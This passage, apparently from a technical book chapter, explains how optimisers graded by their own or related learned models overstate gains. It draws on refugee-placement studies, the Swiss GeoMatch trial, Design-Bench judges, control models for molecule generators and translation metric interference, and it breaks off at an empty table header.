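Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which all four defences hold and the gain is still fictitious. A lottery has assigned refugees to town A or town B, and nearly everyone went to B. Each refugee has one recorded characteristic x, such as a score for language skill, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The outcome is 10x plus noise in both towns, so it makes no difference where anyone goes. (The 10 is for illustration; the argument works for any positive number.)

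The analyst fits the model

ŷ = β₁t + β₂x + β₃tx,

where t is 0 for town A and 1 for town B. The last term allows language skill to matter more in one town than in the other. The truth is β₂ = 10 with the other two coefficients at zero, so the model family contains it.

Since t = 1 for almost everyone, x and tx are nearly identical in the records. Any pair of coefficients with β₂ + β₃ = 10 fits the people in B perfectly. The analyst uses ridge regression, a common form of regularisation that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. That sum is 100 for the true pair (10 and 0) but only 50 for the pair 5 and 5. With a strong enough penalty, ridge regression therefore settles close to 5 and 5, which gives these predictions:

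| Language score | True outcome in either town | Predicted in A | Predicted in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −5 | −10 |
| +1 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The predictions for B are correct, and since B has nearly all the records, the model's test-set accuracy is excellent. But the predictions for A are too high for everyone with a below-average score, so the planner sends those people to A and everyone else to B.

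For a person with a negative x, the model overestimates the outcome in A by −5x. The average overestimate across the whole population, counting zero for people sent to B, is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0. The model therefore predicts a gain of 2 points from a policy that changes nothing. A second ridge model, trained on a new sample from the same lottery, also splits the true coefficient of 10 into roughly 5 and 5 and predicts the same gain. If the true coefficient were 100, the false gain would be 20.

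Bastani and colleagues prove that the false gain can remain even as the number of records grows, the model's error on past data shrinks to zero, and its estimates become perfectly stable. The proof assumes that town A becomes rarer as the dataset grows and that the penalty is heavy. At 95% confidence, its conditions require about a million records, including about 15,000 from town A. Ordinary regression could estimate the effect of language skill in A very well from that many people, and an analyst who tuned the penalty for test-set accuracy would choose a far lighter one.

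The theorem shows that the four defences don't guarantee a correct estimate, but not how often they fail in practice. The mechanism is more plausible in a dataset of 1,000 people with only five in town A, because even a light penalty can outweigh five records.

### Refugee matching with nothing to gain

Resettlement agencies face this kind of decision in practice. In 2018 a team led by Kirk Bansak, Jeremy Ferwerda and Jens Hainmueller proposed a method that trains a model on past arrivals to predict each refugee's chance of employment in each location. An optimisation program then fills the available places to maximise total predicted employment. A second team built a similar tool, Annie MOORE, for an American resettlement agency. Both teams estimated the benefit using the same model that chose the placements, and reported employment gains ranging from 22% to 75%.

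Bastani and colleagues tested this way of grading on simulated refugees for whom no placement policy could help. They gave each refugee an employment probability of

½ × (refugee's part) + ½ × (location's part).

Some refugees are more employable than others and some locations have more jobs, but no refugee benefits more than another from being in a particular location. Every location has a fixed number of slots, and the policy has to fill them all. Total expected employment is therefore always half the sum of the refugee parts plus half the sum of the location parts, with each location's part counted once per slot. Swapping two refugees between locations changes who is likely to find work but not the expected number who do.

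The researchers matched the simulation to published figures for the United States, with 43 locations, 33,000 past arrivals to train on and 1,000 new arrivals to place. They placed the new arrivals at random to create the historical record, then optimised their placement with the model, and repeated this 250 times. The models were well calibrated and fairly accurate. With gradient-boosted trees, the type of model in the 2018 study, self-grading gave an average estimated gain of around 60%, although the true gain was zero.

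A LASSO regression, which sets weak coefficients to zero, and a random forest designed to reduce bias gave smaller false gains. In other versions of the simulation, though, they had larger errors than the boosted trees, so this ranking is not a guide to which model to use.

The team behind Annie MOORE had also checked its results with the bootstrap, which draws new training sets at random from the old one, refits the model to each and grades the same placements again. In the simulation, this did not reduce the LASSO's false gain. It removed most of the forest's false gain and some of the boosted trees', but what remained for the boosted trees was not small. Bootstrap samples reuse the same records, so this check is weaker than sample splitting. The simulation did not include a grading model trained on entirely separate data, so the case against sample splitting rests on the theory.

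The simulation shows that self-grading can produce a reported gain of 60% when there is nothing to gain, so such a figure alone is poor evidence of a benefit. Bastani and colleagues stress that the simulation does not show that the real placement policies are ineffective.

### Grading with outcomes that really happened

Random placement in the past provides another way to measure the plan's benefit. Some refugees went by chance to the town that the planner would now recommend for them, and the agency knows whether they found work. Inverse probability weighting uses only these refugees and weights each one by one divided by the probability of their placement.

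Suppose a lottery sent people to town A with probability 0.8 and to town B with probability 0.2. For 100 of these people, the planner recommends A to 80 and B to 20:

| Recommended town | People | Went there by lottery | Found work there | Weight | Estimated number in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 64 | 32 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 3 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 15 |

The policy's estimated employment rate is (40 + 15)/100 = 55%. Each of the four people in B counts as five, because the lottery sent only a fifth of such people there. This weighting makes the estimate noisy, and if one of the three people who found work in B had not, it would be 50%.

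As a formula, the estimate is

V = [Σ 1(Aᵢ = gᵢ) Yᵢ/πᵢ] ÷ [Σ 1(Aᵢ = gᵢ)/πᵢ],

where Aᵢ is the place where person i went, gᵢ is the recommended place, Yᵢ is 1 if the person found work and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability of the placement. The expression 1(Aᵢ = gᵢ) is 1 when the two places are the same and 0 when they differ. In the example, the bottom sum is 100.

The predictor appears nowhere in the formula. Its errors can lead the planner to recommend the wrong town, but they can't raise the grade. The method does need several conditions:

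- Placement was random, or depended only on recorded characteristics.
- The analyst knows the placement probabilities, and every recommended placement had some chance of happening.
- One person's placement does not affect another's result.
- The planner has not used the outcomes that will grade it.

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), an earlier paper by Bastani and colleagues, meets the last condition by giving the optimiser the characteristics of the people in the test set but not their outcomes.

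The doubly robust variant starts from the predictor's own estimate and uses the same matched people to correct it:

V = (1/N) Σ [f̂(xᵢ, gᵢ) + 1(Aᵢ = gᵢ)(Yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ, Aᵢ))/πᵢ].

Suppose the predictor gives everyone recommended to A a 50% chance of work and everyone recommended to B a 90% chance. Self-grading gives 40 + 18 = 58 people in work. Among the 64 people who went to A, the predicted number in work was 32 and 32 found work, so no correction is needed. Among the four who went to B, the predicted number was 3.6, but only three found work. The shortfall of 0.6 has a weight of 5, so the correction is −3 and the final estimate is 55.

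Plain weighting gave the same answer because the predictions in this example don't vary within each group. When they do vary and are reasonably good, the doubly robust estimate is usually less noisy, because the weights multiply only the gap between the actual and predicted outcomes. Dudík, Langford and Li combined the two methods for this reason in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011). The combined estimate is called doubly robust because it comes close to the truth if either the placement probabilities or the predictions are right. According to *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015), self-grading typically has a much larger bias than weighting when the probabilities are well estimated.

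When there are many locations, few people will have gone to the one recommended for them. If the 43 locations were equal in size, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have done so by chance. With an employment rate of 34%, the standard error of the weighted estimate would be about 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would require outcomes for about 24,000 refugees, and the planner must not have used any of those outcomes.

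Bastani and colleagues call this the "medium data" problem. About 30,000 records are enough to train a model that passes the usual checks, but too few for weighting to confirm or refute the model's estimate. The user then has a precise estimate from the model that may be badly biased, and an unbiased estimate from weighting that is very imprecise. The precise one tends to look more convincing.

### The American gains re-estimated

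Before publishing their critique, Bastani and colleagues sent it to the researchers whose method they had simulated. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues responded in May 2026 with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, which re-estimates the gains with weighting. It uses records from a large American resettlement agency and describes the agency's past placements as quasi-random because officers did not base them on expected employment.

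One set-up used the original data, models and placements from 2018. The other used all the placements from 2016 and a newer type of model, Bayesian additive regression trees. In some versions, the researchers pooled the locations that had each received less than 1% of arrivals. The planner treats these as a single place and distributes people among them at random, which avoids very large weights. The table shows half of the ten versions, with gains in percentage points over actual employment rates of about 34%:

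| Version | Self-grading | Weighting (95% interval) | Doubly robust (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 models | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| 2018 models, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| Newer models | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Newer models, small locations pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |
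| Newer models, small locations pooled, arrivals placed one at a time | 6.5 | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) |

Self-grading produced a smaller estimated gain than weighting in six of the ten versions, so it was not consistently too optimistic. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models detected real differences in how well people fit different places but understated them. Boosted trees limit each tree's size and shrink its contribution, which can bring the predictions closer together and make the best placements look worse than they are. The newer models average over many possible explanations of the data. If their starting assumptions are reasonable, the average is right even for placements the planner chose for their high scores.

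Regularisation therefore has opposite effects in the two accounts. In the example with towns A and B, the towns did not really differ, and the penalty created an apparent difference. In the account of Bansak and colleagues, the differences are real and regularisation makes them look smaller. Both effects can occur, and which dominates depends on how large the real differences are and how the analyst tunes the model. Knowing that a model is regularised isn't enough to tell which dominates, since boosted trees also produced the false gain of 60% in the simulation.

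Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results, but their intervals are too wide to establish this. For the 2018 models, the interval runs from −0.4 to 28.8, so the self-graded figure of 13.2 could be as much as 13.6 points too high or 15.6 points too low. The data are compatible with no gain and with a gain twice as large as the model predicted.

The other versions largely reuse the same arrivals, so they add less evidence than the same number of independent analyses would. Four of the ten weighted intervals include zero. The doubly robust estimates are positive in every version, and most of their intervals exclude zero, though some only barely. On balance, the re-analysis makes it likely that matching would have raised employment in the United States, but it provides little evidence on whether self-grading overstated the gain by half.

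*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* proposes getting more conclusive results from the same data by searching for policies that trade off the expected gain against the chance that weighting will confirm it statistically. This favours policies closer to the past random placements, because such policies avoid the large weights that make estimates noisy. The user may accept a smaller expected benefit in return for better evidence that it exists.

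### The Swiss trial

A randomised trial avoids the problem of rare placements, because researchers can compare people who received the planner's recommendations with people who did not. The Immigration Policy Lab (2018), a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, announced such a trial in Switzerland. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, September 2026) reported the results.

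The trial ran from January 2020 to June 2023. When a placement officer entered an eligible case (one person or a family), a computer randomly assigned it to one of two methods for recommending a canton. Half the cases got a recommendation from GeoMatch, a tool that predicts employment with boosted trees. For the other half, the recommended canton was drawn at random under the same quotas, which approximates the usual Swiss procedure. The officers saw the same screen either way and did not know which method had been used. They followed the recommendation in about 97% of cases.

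Each group had its own set of places, and the sets matched in the number of places per canton and origin group. GeoMatch therefore could not raise employment by sending more people to cantons with many jobs. Any gain had to come from matching individuals to the cantons where they in particular would do better, the effect that Bastani and colleagues had left out of their simulation.

The main outcome was the share of months in which the adults in a case had work during the first three years:

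| Year of placement | Cases | Share of months in work without GeoMatch | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 2,000 | 22.3% | 2.2 (0.05 to 4.33) |
| 2021–2023 | 1,709 | 22.0% | 2.7 (0.39 to 5.03) |
| 2022–2023 | 1,212 | 22.3% | 3.9 (1.11 to 6.68) |

The result for all cases is the one the researchers specified in a plan they registered before receiving any employment data. It amounts to about 10% more time in work. The interval only just excludes zero, so the trial is good but not overwhelming evidence that matching helps, and the true gain could be very small.

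The researchers did not plan the comparison between years in advance, although they had warned in their plan that models trained on pre-pandemic data might do badly during the pandemic. The gain was 4.6 points larger in 2022–2023 than in 2020–2021, with a p-value of 0.039 after adjusting for the refugees' characteristics and 0.070 without the adjustment. There is also some evidence that the model predicted poorly during the pandemic. In 2020–2021, its ranking of the better half of the cantons had almost no relation to who found work, whereas in the later years higher-ranked cantons had better results. The pandemic is therefore a plausible reason for the weak early results, but the 3.9 points are less reliable than a result for a group chosen beforehand.

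The trial's leaders had also developed the tool, but the blinding and the use of official employment records limit how much this could have influenced the results.

### What the model had predicted

The 2018 study used records from 1999–2013 to estimate that better placement in Switzerland would have raised third-year employment from 15% to 26% among people who arrived in 2013, a gain of 11 points. The closest figure from the trial is individual employment in the 36th month, which rose by 4.6 points (interval 0.8 to 8.5) from 44.8%. This is a little under half of the predicted gain, which lies outside the interval.

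The gap looks much larger in relative terms, 73% against about 10%, mainly because employment was much higher in the trial. A gain of 4.6 points on the original base of 15% would have been a relative gain of 31%.

The winner's curse may explain part of the shortfall, but the trial also tested a more restricted policy than the prediction assumed. The 2018 calculation placed a whole year's arrivals at once and had no quotas for origin groups, so it could send people to cantons where many others from their country lived or where they knew the language. In the trial, GeoMatch had to place cases as they arrived, distribute each origin group across the cantons in fixed proportions, and use only half the available places. It also had less information about each refugee. The trial can't separate the effect of these differences from an error in the original estimate.

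Bansak and colleagues also compared the trial's results with the deployed model's own predictions for the cantons where people went. This is a fairer test of self-grading because the prediction and the result cover the same policy and the same people. For 2022–2023, the predicted gain was 3.0 points and the actual gain was 3.9, so self-grading did not overstate the benefit. But the interval was 1.1 to 6.7, so the true gain could be anywhere from little more than a third of the prediction to more than twice the prediction. For 2020–2021, the model also predicted a gain, but the actual effect was indistinguishable from zero. A self-graded estimate can therefore be about right in one period and wrong in another, and the user can't tell which from the estimate alone.

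The Swiss trial can't directly settle the argument about the American figures. The American agencies record whether refugees have work about 90 days after arrival, while the main Swiss outcome covers three years, and the Swiss control group worked in only 7% of months during the first year. The American models used education and knowledge of English, but the Swiss register doesn't record education or language proficiency. Refugees in the United States went to about 43 local sites, whereas Swiss officers chose among 26 cantons under strict quotas. The Swiss gain of 2.2 points therefore doesn't show that the American estimate of 13.2 was six times too high, nor does a positive result in Switzerland confirm the American gain. Settling the argument would require a trial in the United States, or weighting with many more American records.

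## Can a second learned model act as the judge?

A trial like the Swiss one takes years. A researcher with a new protein planner may want to compare it with ten others on thousands of designs, more than a laboratory can make and measure. Researchers in many fields therefore grade designs with a learned judge, a second trained model used in place of the experiment. The judge is useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from the predictor's. If both models overrate the same designs, the planner will appear to have succeeded when it has only exploited the predictor.

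### The judges in Design-Bench

The *Design-Bench* test problems of Trabucco and colleagues include both exact grading and learned judges:

| Task | What the planner designs | What grades the design |
|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 and TF Bind 10 | A DNA sequence of 8 or 10 letters | A table of measured values for every possible sequence |
| NAS | A neural network that recognises images | Training the network and testing it |
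| Ant and D'Kitty Morphology | The body of a walking robot | A physics simulator |
| Hopper Controller | The 5,126 weights of a robot's controller | A physics simulator |
| Superconductor | A chemical formula | A random forest |
| ChEMBL | A drug-like molecule | A random forest |

The two random forests are learned judges. On held-out measured examples, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the true values for Superconductor and 0.71 for ChEMBL. Trabucco and colleagues chose this ChEMBL problem because a random forest could predict it unusually well. For most other laboratory tests in the same database, the correlation was below 0.5.

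They acknowledge that the judges may not always be accurate, but defend them on three grounds. First, the judges learn from more data than the planner receives, including better designs. For Superconductor, the planner gets only the lowest-ranked 80% of the 21,263 materials. Second, experts built many of the judges around hand-designed features, which should make the judges more accurate on unfamiliar designs. Third, a benchmark that required physical experiments would be too slow and expensive to use, and one that excluded problems requiring them would omit a large share of practical applications.

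The practical argument is strong, but the other two have limits. Extra data help the judge when the planner's proposals resemble the hidden designs, but much less when they resemble nothing in either dataset. The judge's data also include all of the planner's data, so a faulty record can cause errors in both models. The ChEMBL judge takes molecules as the same token strings as the planner, so it has no obvious advantage from expert features.

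Trabucco and colleagues tried two other biological tasks with learned judges. In GFP, the planner designs a green fluorescent protein of 237 amino acids to glow brightly. In UTR, it designs a 50-letter sequence that affects how much protein a cell makes. Trabucco and colleagues left both tasks out of the final benchmark because the planners' scores were too similar. On GFP, eight of the ten planners scored either 0.864 or 0.865. Other papers still use both tasks, including *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (Rimon, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2026).

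### The same planners under different judges

Surana and colleagues tested whether a ranking of 12 planners stays the same when the judge changes. They ran each planner eight times on GFP and on UTR, took 128 designs from each run, and ranked the planners by the average of their best scores. They then retrained the *Design-Bench* judge with five random seeds, which changes only the randomness in training. This variation matters because *Design-Bench* supplied the judges' training code but not the trained models, so each research group used a slightly different judge.

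For GFP, they also tried two judges with other architectures, TAPE and ESM-1b. The table shows the ranks of five of the 12 planners:

| Planner | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | TAPE | ESM-1b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BootGen | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| CbAS | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| MINs | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| GFN-AL | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
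| BO-qEI | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2 |

Three planners came first across the five seeds, so researchers could have reported any of them as the best, depending on the seed. On UTR, BootGen came first with every seed, but the rank of another planner, CMA-ES, ranged from second to eighth.

Ranks can exaggerate disagreement when scores are close. Most of the planners had almost identical GFP scores in Trabucco and colleagues' test, so the changes at the top of the ranking probably mean that the judge's scores could not distinguish between good planners. The same four planners ranked worst with all five seeds. The change of architecture is more serious, because ESM-1b ranked first and second two planners that the other judges ranked near the bottom.

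The GFP judge's accuracy does not rule out this weakness. Trabucco and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.85 with measured brightness. But about 40% of the proteins in the data barely glow, and about 60% glow brightly. A judge that sorted proteins perfectly into these two groups, but could not order the proteins within either, would have a rank correlation of

√(3 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.85.

A judge could therefore reach the reported accuracy without being able to rank bright proteins, which it must do to compare good planners. Surana and colleagues suggest that the judges may be predicting one of two typical values for every protein.

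### Scores for unfamiliar sequences

The UTR dataset contains 280,000 of about 10³⁰ possible sequences. The best measured value in it is 0.73, but the judge gives 0.78 to a sequence of 50 As and 0.86 to one of 50 Ts. Nobody has measured those two sequences, so the scores could be right, but a single repeated letter is very unlikely to beat every sequence in the dataset. Surana and colleagues think BootGen won on UTR by exploiting this weakness in the judge.

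A result from Rimon and colleagues shows the same problem for proteins. CMA-ES's proposals for GFP, which has 237 amino acids, were at an average distance of 183 from the nearest reference sequence. Proteins in the GFP data have at most 15 changes from the natural one. A protein this different from every known example would almost certainly not glow, but the judge gave the best proposal a score of 0.50 on a scale where about 1 is excellent.

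Surana and colleagues compared a learned judge with the truth on TF Bind 8, for which all 65,536 sequences have measured values. They trained the type of judge used for UTR on 1% of the sequences and checked its scores on the other 99%. Its errors were larger on sequences it had not seen, especially the worst sequences and the best ones, which matter most to someone using a planner.

The test shows which sequences such a judge gets wrong, but it doesn't measure how large the error is on UTR. A 1% sample covers a far larger share of the possible sequences than the UTR data do, which makes the test easier. However, the sample contains only about 655 sequences, while the UTR judge was trained on about 260,000, which makes the test harder.

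### Plausibility filters

Surana and colleagues propose checking designs for biological plausibility before trusting their scores. For DNA, they calculate the share of each letter, the combined share of G and C, and the length of single-letter runs. For proteins, they calculate molecular weight, the share of aromatic amino acids, the pH at which the protein has no net charge, average water-repellence, and an instability index. A design passes if every measure lies within the middle 99% of values in a reference dataset.

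On UTR, more than 90% of the designs from five planners passed the filter, but fewer than 30% did for six others, including BootGen. On GFP, 5.5% of GFN-AL's designs passed and none of BO-qEI's did. ESM-1b ranked these two planners highest, so the filter would have flagged ESM-1b's most surprising rankings.

The filters take little compute and would reject the sequences of 50 As and 50 Ts, but passing them is weak evidence that a design works. Shuffling a protein's amino acids would almost certainly destroy its function without changing its weight, aromatic share or average water-repellence. Pass rates also depend on the reference data. Six planners that did well against the UTR dataset had much lower pass rates against a database of natural human sequences. A filter can also reject a design that is unusual because it is better than anything known. Surana and colleagues say that their measures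 are not exhaustive and that more specific ones are needed.

### When the judge also guides the search

Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory DNA Sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning*, graded planners with a model of gene activity in human cells. In one experiment, the planners could search on the judge's own scores. In another, they searched on a separate predictor trained on a subset of the data that excluded the most active sequences, and the judge scored only the finished designs. The table shows the average judged score of the best 16 designs for K562, a line of blood cells:

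| Planner | Search guided by the judge | Search guided by a separate predictor |
|---|---|---|
| PEX | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| TACO | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| AdaLead | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| CMA-ES | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The three planners that scored highest in the first experiment saw their scores fall the most in the second, so part of their success may have come from exploiting the judge. But the separate predictor also had less data, so it may have guided the search less well. Yang and colleagues did not measure the designs in cells, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

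### Control models for molecules

Drug researchers have a more careful way to use trained models to look for exploitation. Such checks are still needed. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* (2025) lists biases in the scoring model among the risks of automated molecule design, and *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) lists "surrogate misalignment" as a persistent failure.

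In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019), Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues studied planners that look for molecules active against a biological target. They randomly split a dataset into two halves with the same ratio of active to inactive molecules, and trained three random forests of the same design. Each forest's score for a molecule is the share of its trees that classify the molecule as active.

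| Score | Training data | Role | What it means if this score stays low while the optimisation score rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation score | First half | Guides the planner | |
| Model control | First half, new random seed | Only observes | The gain depends on accidents of one training run |
| Data control | Second half | Only observes | The gain depends on accidents of the training run or of the first half's data |

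If the data control score is lower than the model control score, the extra gap probably comes from the particular molecules in the first half. Neither control can reveal an error that all three forests share, such as one caused by the way they all describe molecules.

Renz and colleagues ran three kinds of planner on three targets. The optimisation score rose throughout, but the control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. They concluded that the planners were exploiting biases of the model and its data, and recommended stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. But the data for the control model then can't be used to train the predictor, and the control score is no longer a fully independent check once it is used to decide when to end the search.

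### Did the search cause the gap?

In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) replied that the forests might have disagreed before any search. To check, they held 10% of each dataset out of training for all three forests and added close chemical variants of those molecules to the held-out set. For the target EGFR, even the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data control scores below 0.2. On all three targets, the average difference between the two scores reached about 0.3 among the highest-scoring molecules.

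The gap appeared even though no planner had designed these molecules. Langevin and colleagues had looked at molecules that one forest rated highly, and this selection caused the gap through the winner's curse. The gap was severe because the datasets were small, with only 667 to 842 molecules per target and as few as 40 active ones.

They then estimated how large a gap to expect if the planners did no special exploitation. For each molecule in the search, they drew control scores at random from held-out molecules with similar optimisation scores. The control scores during the search never fell below the resulting 95% range. The original disagreement between the forests could therefore account for the whole gap, although Langevin and colleagues note that this doesn't prove there was no exploitation.

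A further test used two tasks on which the forests agreed from the start. For the target JAK2, the forests had more trees and at least three molecules in each final branch, which makes a forest less sensitive to single examples. For another target, ALDH1, the data was split so that each half contained one molecule from each pair of similar molecules. The gap between optimisation and control scores almost disappeared in both tasks.

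The ALDH1 result is less reassuring than it looks, because pairing similar molecules makes the two halves nearly the same and the data control model a less independent judge. The JAK2 result does not have this weakness. But in both tasks, Langevin and colleagues also started the search from molecules like those in the training data, whereas Renz and colleagues started from a random selection of a large database. The better starting point may explain part of the improvement.

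The reply changes the likely remedy more than the practical risk. If the forests disagree about ordinary molecules, better data or a more stable predictor should help, and a gentler search may not be enough. But the optimisation score is too high whether or not they disagree about ordinary molecules.

Even when the forests agreed, the molecules were also not always useful. On both new tasks, one of the planners produced molecules with features that chemists would reject, such as repeated tetrazole rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds. The control models scored these molecules about as highly as the optimised model did. All three models had learned to predict activity from similar data, and none measured whether a molecule was a realistic drug.

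### Metric interference in machine translation

Translation researchers can compare learned judges with human ratings. They usually grade translation systems with automatic metrics. The older metrics BLEU and chrF count words or letter sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. Newer metrics, such as COMET and BLEURT, are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Developers also use these metrics to improve their systems. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for then grading the improved system with the same metric or a related one.

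In one common method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, a system generates several translations and selects the one most similar to the rest according to a metric M. With N candidates, it chooses the translation h with the highest value of

(1/N) Σ M(h, h′),

where h′ runs over the candidates. Pombal and colleagues used 20 candidates per sentence for English to Chinese and compared the results with ordinary output, for which the system chooses the most probable next word at each step:

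| Metric that selects the translation | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary output) | 43.2 | 44.5 | 87.2 | 72.9 |
| chrF | 43.5 | 44.0 | 87.2 | 72.8 |
| COMET | 39.8 | 40.2 | 88.4 | 72.6 |
| BLEURT | 38.9 | 39.1 | 87.1 | 74.3 |

Each of the three metrics gives its highest score to the translations that it selected. When COMET selects, its own score rises by 1.2 points, while BLEURT, chrF and BLEU all fall. Between systems that did not use COMET, a 1.2-point difference would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time.

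Language models that act as judges had the same problem. When one called Prometheus 2 selected Chinese-to-English translations, the average rating it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but their COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

The effect was weaker when a metric was used only to select training data. Pombal and colleagues trained versions of a small language model, each on 80,000 examples chosen from 10 million either at random or by one of three neural metrics. Each metric favoured the model trained on its own selection. But most metrics, including the word-matching ones, gave higher scores to models trained on selected data than to the one trained on random data. The scores are therefore evidence that filtering helps, but they don't show which filter is best.

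### What the human ratings showed

Pombal and colleagues examined human ratings of English-to-Chinese translations from a 2024 competition. They compared two strong systems with four others that had not used COMET. One of the strong systems selected its translations with COMET, and the other, GPT-4, did not. For the same difference in human ratings, COMET gave the system that used it a larger advantage over the four others than it gave GPT-4. The two strong systems differ in other ways, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of selecting with COMET, but the result matches the pattern among the automatic metrics.

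Using a related metric only partly solved the problem. When BLEURT selected the translations, COMET scores were still too high relative to chrF, though by less than when COMET selected them. Pombal and colleagues attribute this to the metrics' similar training data and architectures. The two metrics' scores for individual translations correlate at 0.75. Two accurate metrics would also correlate, so this alone doesn't prove that they share errors, but the inflated scores suggest that they do.

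Translations selected by a neural metric can be better than ordinary output even when the metric overstates the improvement. In several earlier studies, people preferred translations selected this way. chrF and BLEU understate quality when they penalise a good translation for using different words from the reference.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST. They train a model to predict the interfering metric's score from the scores of other metrics, using only systems that the interfering metric did not influence. For the affected system, they replace the inflated score with the model's prediction. On most language pairs in the 2024 competition, MINTADJUST ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics. It cannot remove an error that all the other metrics share, because it relies on their scores.

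### How independent is a judge?

The correlation between the two models' errors determines how much exaggeration a judge can remove. In the earlier model with normal true values (spread τ) and normal errors (spread σ), an option with predicted gain s has an average true gain of s × τ²/(τ² + σ²). If the judge's errors also have spread σ, and their correlation with the predictor's errors is ρ, the average judged gain is

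s × (τ² + ρσ²)/(τ² + σ²).

The judge therefore removes a fraction 1 − ρ of the exaggeration. With σ = τ = 1, the best of 100 options has a predicted gain of 3.55 and a true gain of 1.77. A judge with unrelated errors gives 1.77 on average, but one with ρ = 0.5 gives 2.66 and one with ρ = 0.75 gives 3.11. Averaging ten judges doesn't help if each has the same correlation with the predictor, because the shared part of the error remains in the average.

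The correlation depends on what the two models have in common:

| What differs between judge and predictor | Errors the judge can expose | Errors the two may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed only | Accidents of one training run | Errors from the data, the features or the type of model |
| Training records | Lucky or unlucky examples | Errors from the type of model, and gaps in both datasets |
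| Architecture or input features | Errors in how one type of model handles unfamiliar options | Faulty records and systematic mistakes by labellers |
| Labellers or measuring method | Mistakes of particular people or instruments | Mistakes that most people or instruments make |

Changing only the records used to train the judge is equivalent to sample splitting in policy evaluation. The "gold" reward model had the same architecture as its predictors but a different size, and Bakshi and Bose's two human evaluators differed only as labellers.

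A difference in what the judge measures is harder to classify. A judge with a different target, such as whether a laboratory can make a molecule, can expose failures that no model of biological activity would detect, but its score may also have little to do with the user's goal. For example, chrF is less closely related to COMET than BLEURT is, but a drop in chrF can be a false alarm because chrF measures overlap with one reference translation.

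### When is agreement informative?

Disagreement between the judge and the predictor is often easier to interpret than agreement. When Rimon and colleagues tracked two planners on GFP and UTR, the judge's score rose and then fell as the search progressed, while the predictor's score kept rising. Although the judge was a trained model, the decline gave good reason to suspect exploitation. A researcher can check whether the search caused such a gap by using Langevin and colleagues' comparison, which measures how far the two models disagree on ordinary options with similar predicted values.

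The value of the judge's agreement depends on how often it accepts the bad designs that the predictor wrongly accepted. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 designs are good, and the predictor accepts 90% of the good designs and 5% of the bad ones. It accepts 90 good designs and 495 bad ones, so about 15% of the accepted designs are good.

A judge with the same accuracy then checks the designs that the predictor accepted. If its errors are unrelated to the predictor's, it accepts 81 of the good designs and about 25 of the bad ones, which raises the share of good designs to 77%. If it shares many of the predictor's errors and accepts 60% of the 495 bad designs, the share rises only to 21%. Both judges could have the same test-set accuracy. To tell which one is in use, a researcher needs the true values of some of these designs.

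## How should an independent ground-truth check be designed?

To learn how far to trust a planner, someone has to carry out some of its plans and measure the results without using the predictor. The measurement can range from a number in a table to a trial that lasts for years. The planner must not have access to the measurement beforehand, and the measurement must cover the options the planner picks.

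### What each check can detect

The most convenient check is a complete table of measured values. Fannjiang and Park (2025), in *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design*, used one for GB1, a protein that binds to antibodies. A laboratory had measured the binding of every variant at four positions, which makes 20⁴ = 160,000 proteins, so the researchers could look up the true value of any design. Such tables exist only for small problems, because the number of variants grows quickly and ten positions would already give about ten trillion.

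A simulator computes a plan's true outcome only if the simulated task is the one that matters. If the plan is for a physical robot, the simulator is another model with its own errors.

A proof checker verifies that each step of a mathematical proof follows from the rules of logic. Running a program on test inputs is a weaker check, because it covers only those inputs.

Laboratory tests measure the option itself. Randomised trials compare people who get the planner's choice with people who don't, as in the Swiss refugee trial. In blind human judgement, people rate results without knowing which method produced them.

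The table compares these checks on the four ways in which a score misled the homeowner:

| Check | Lucky error | Off-data input | Non-causal feature | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
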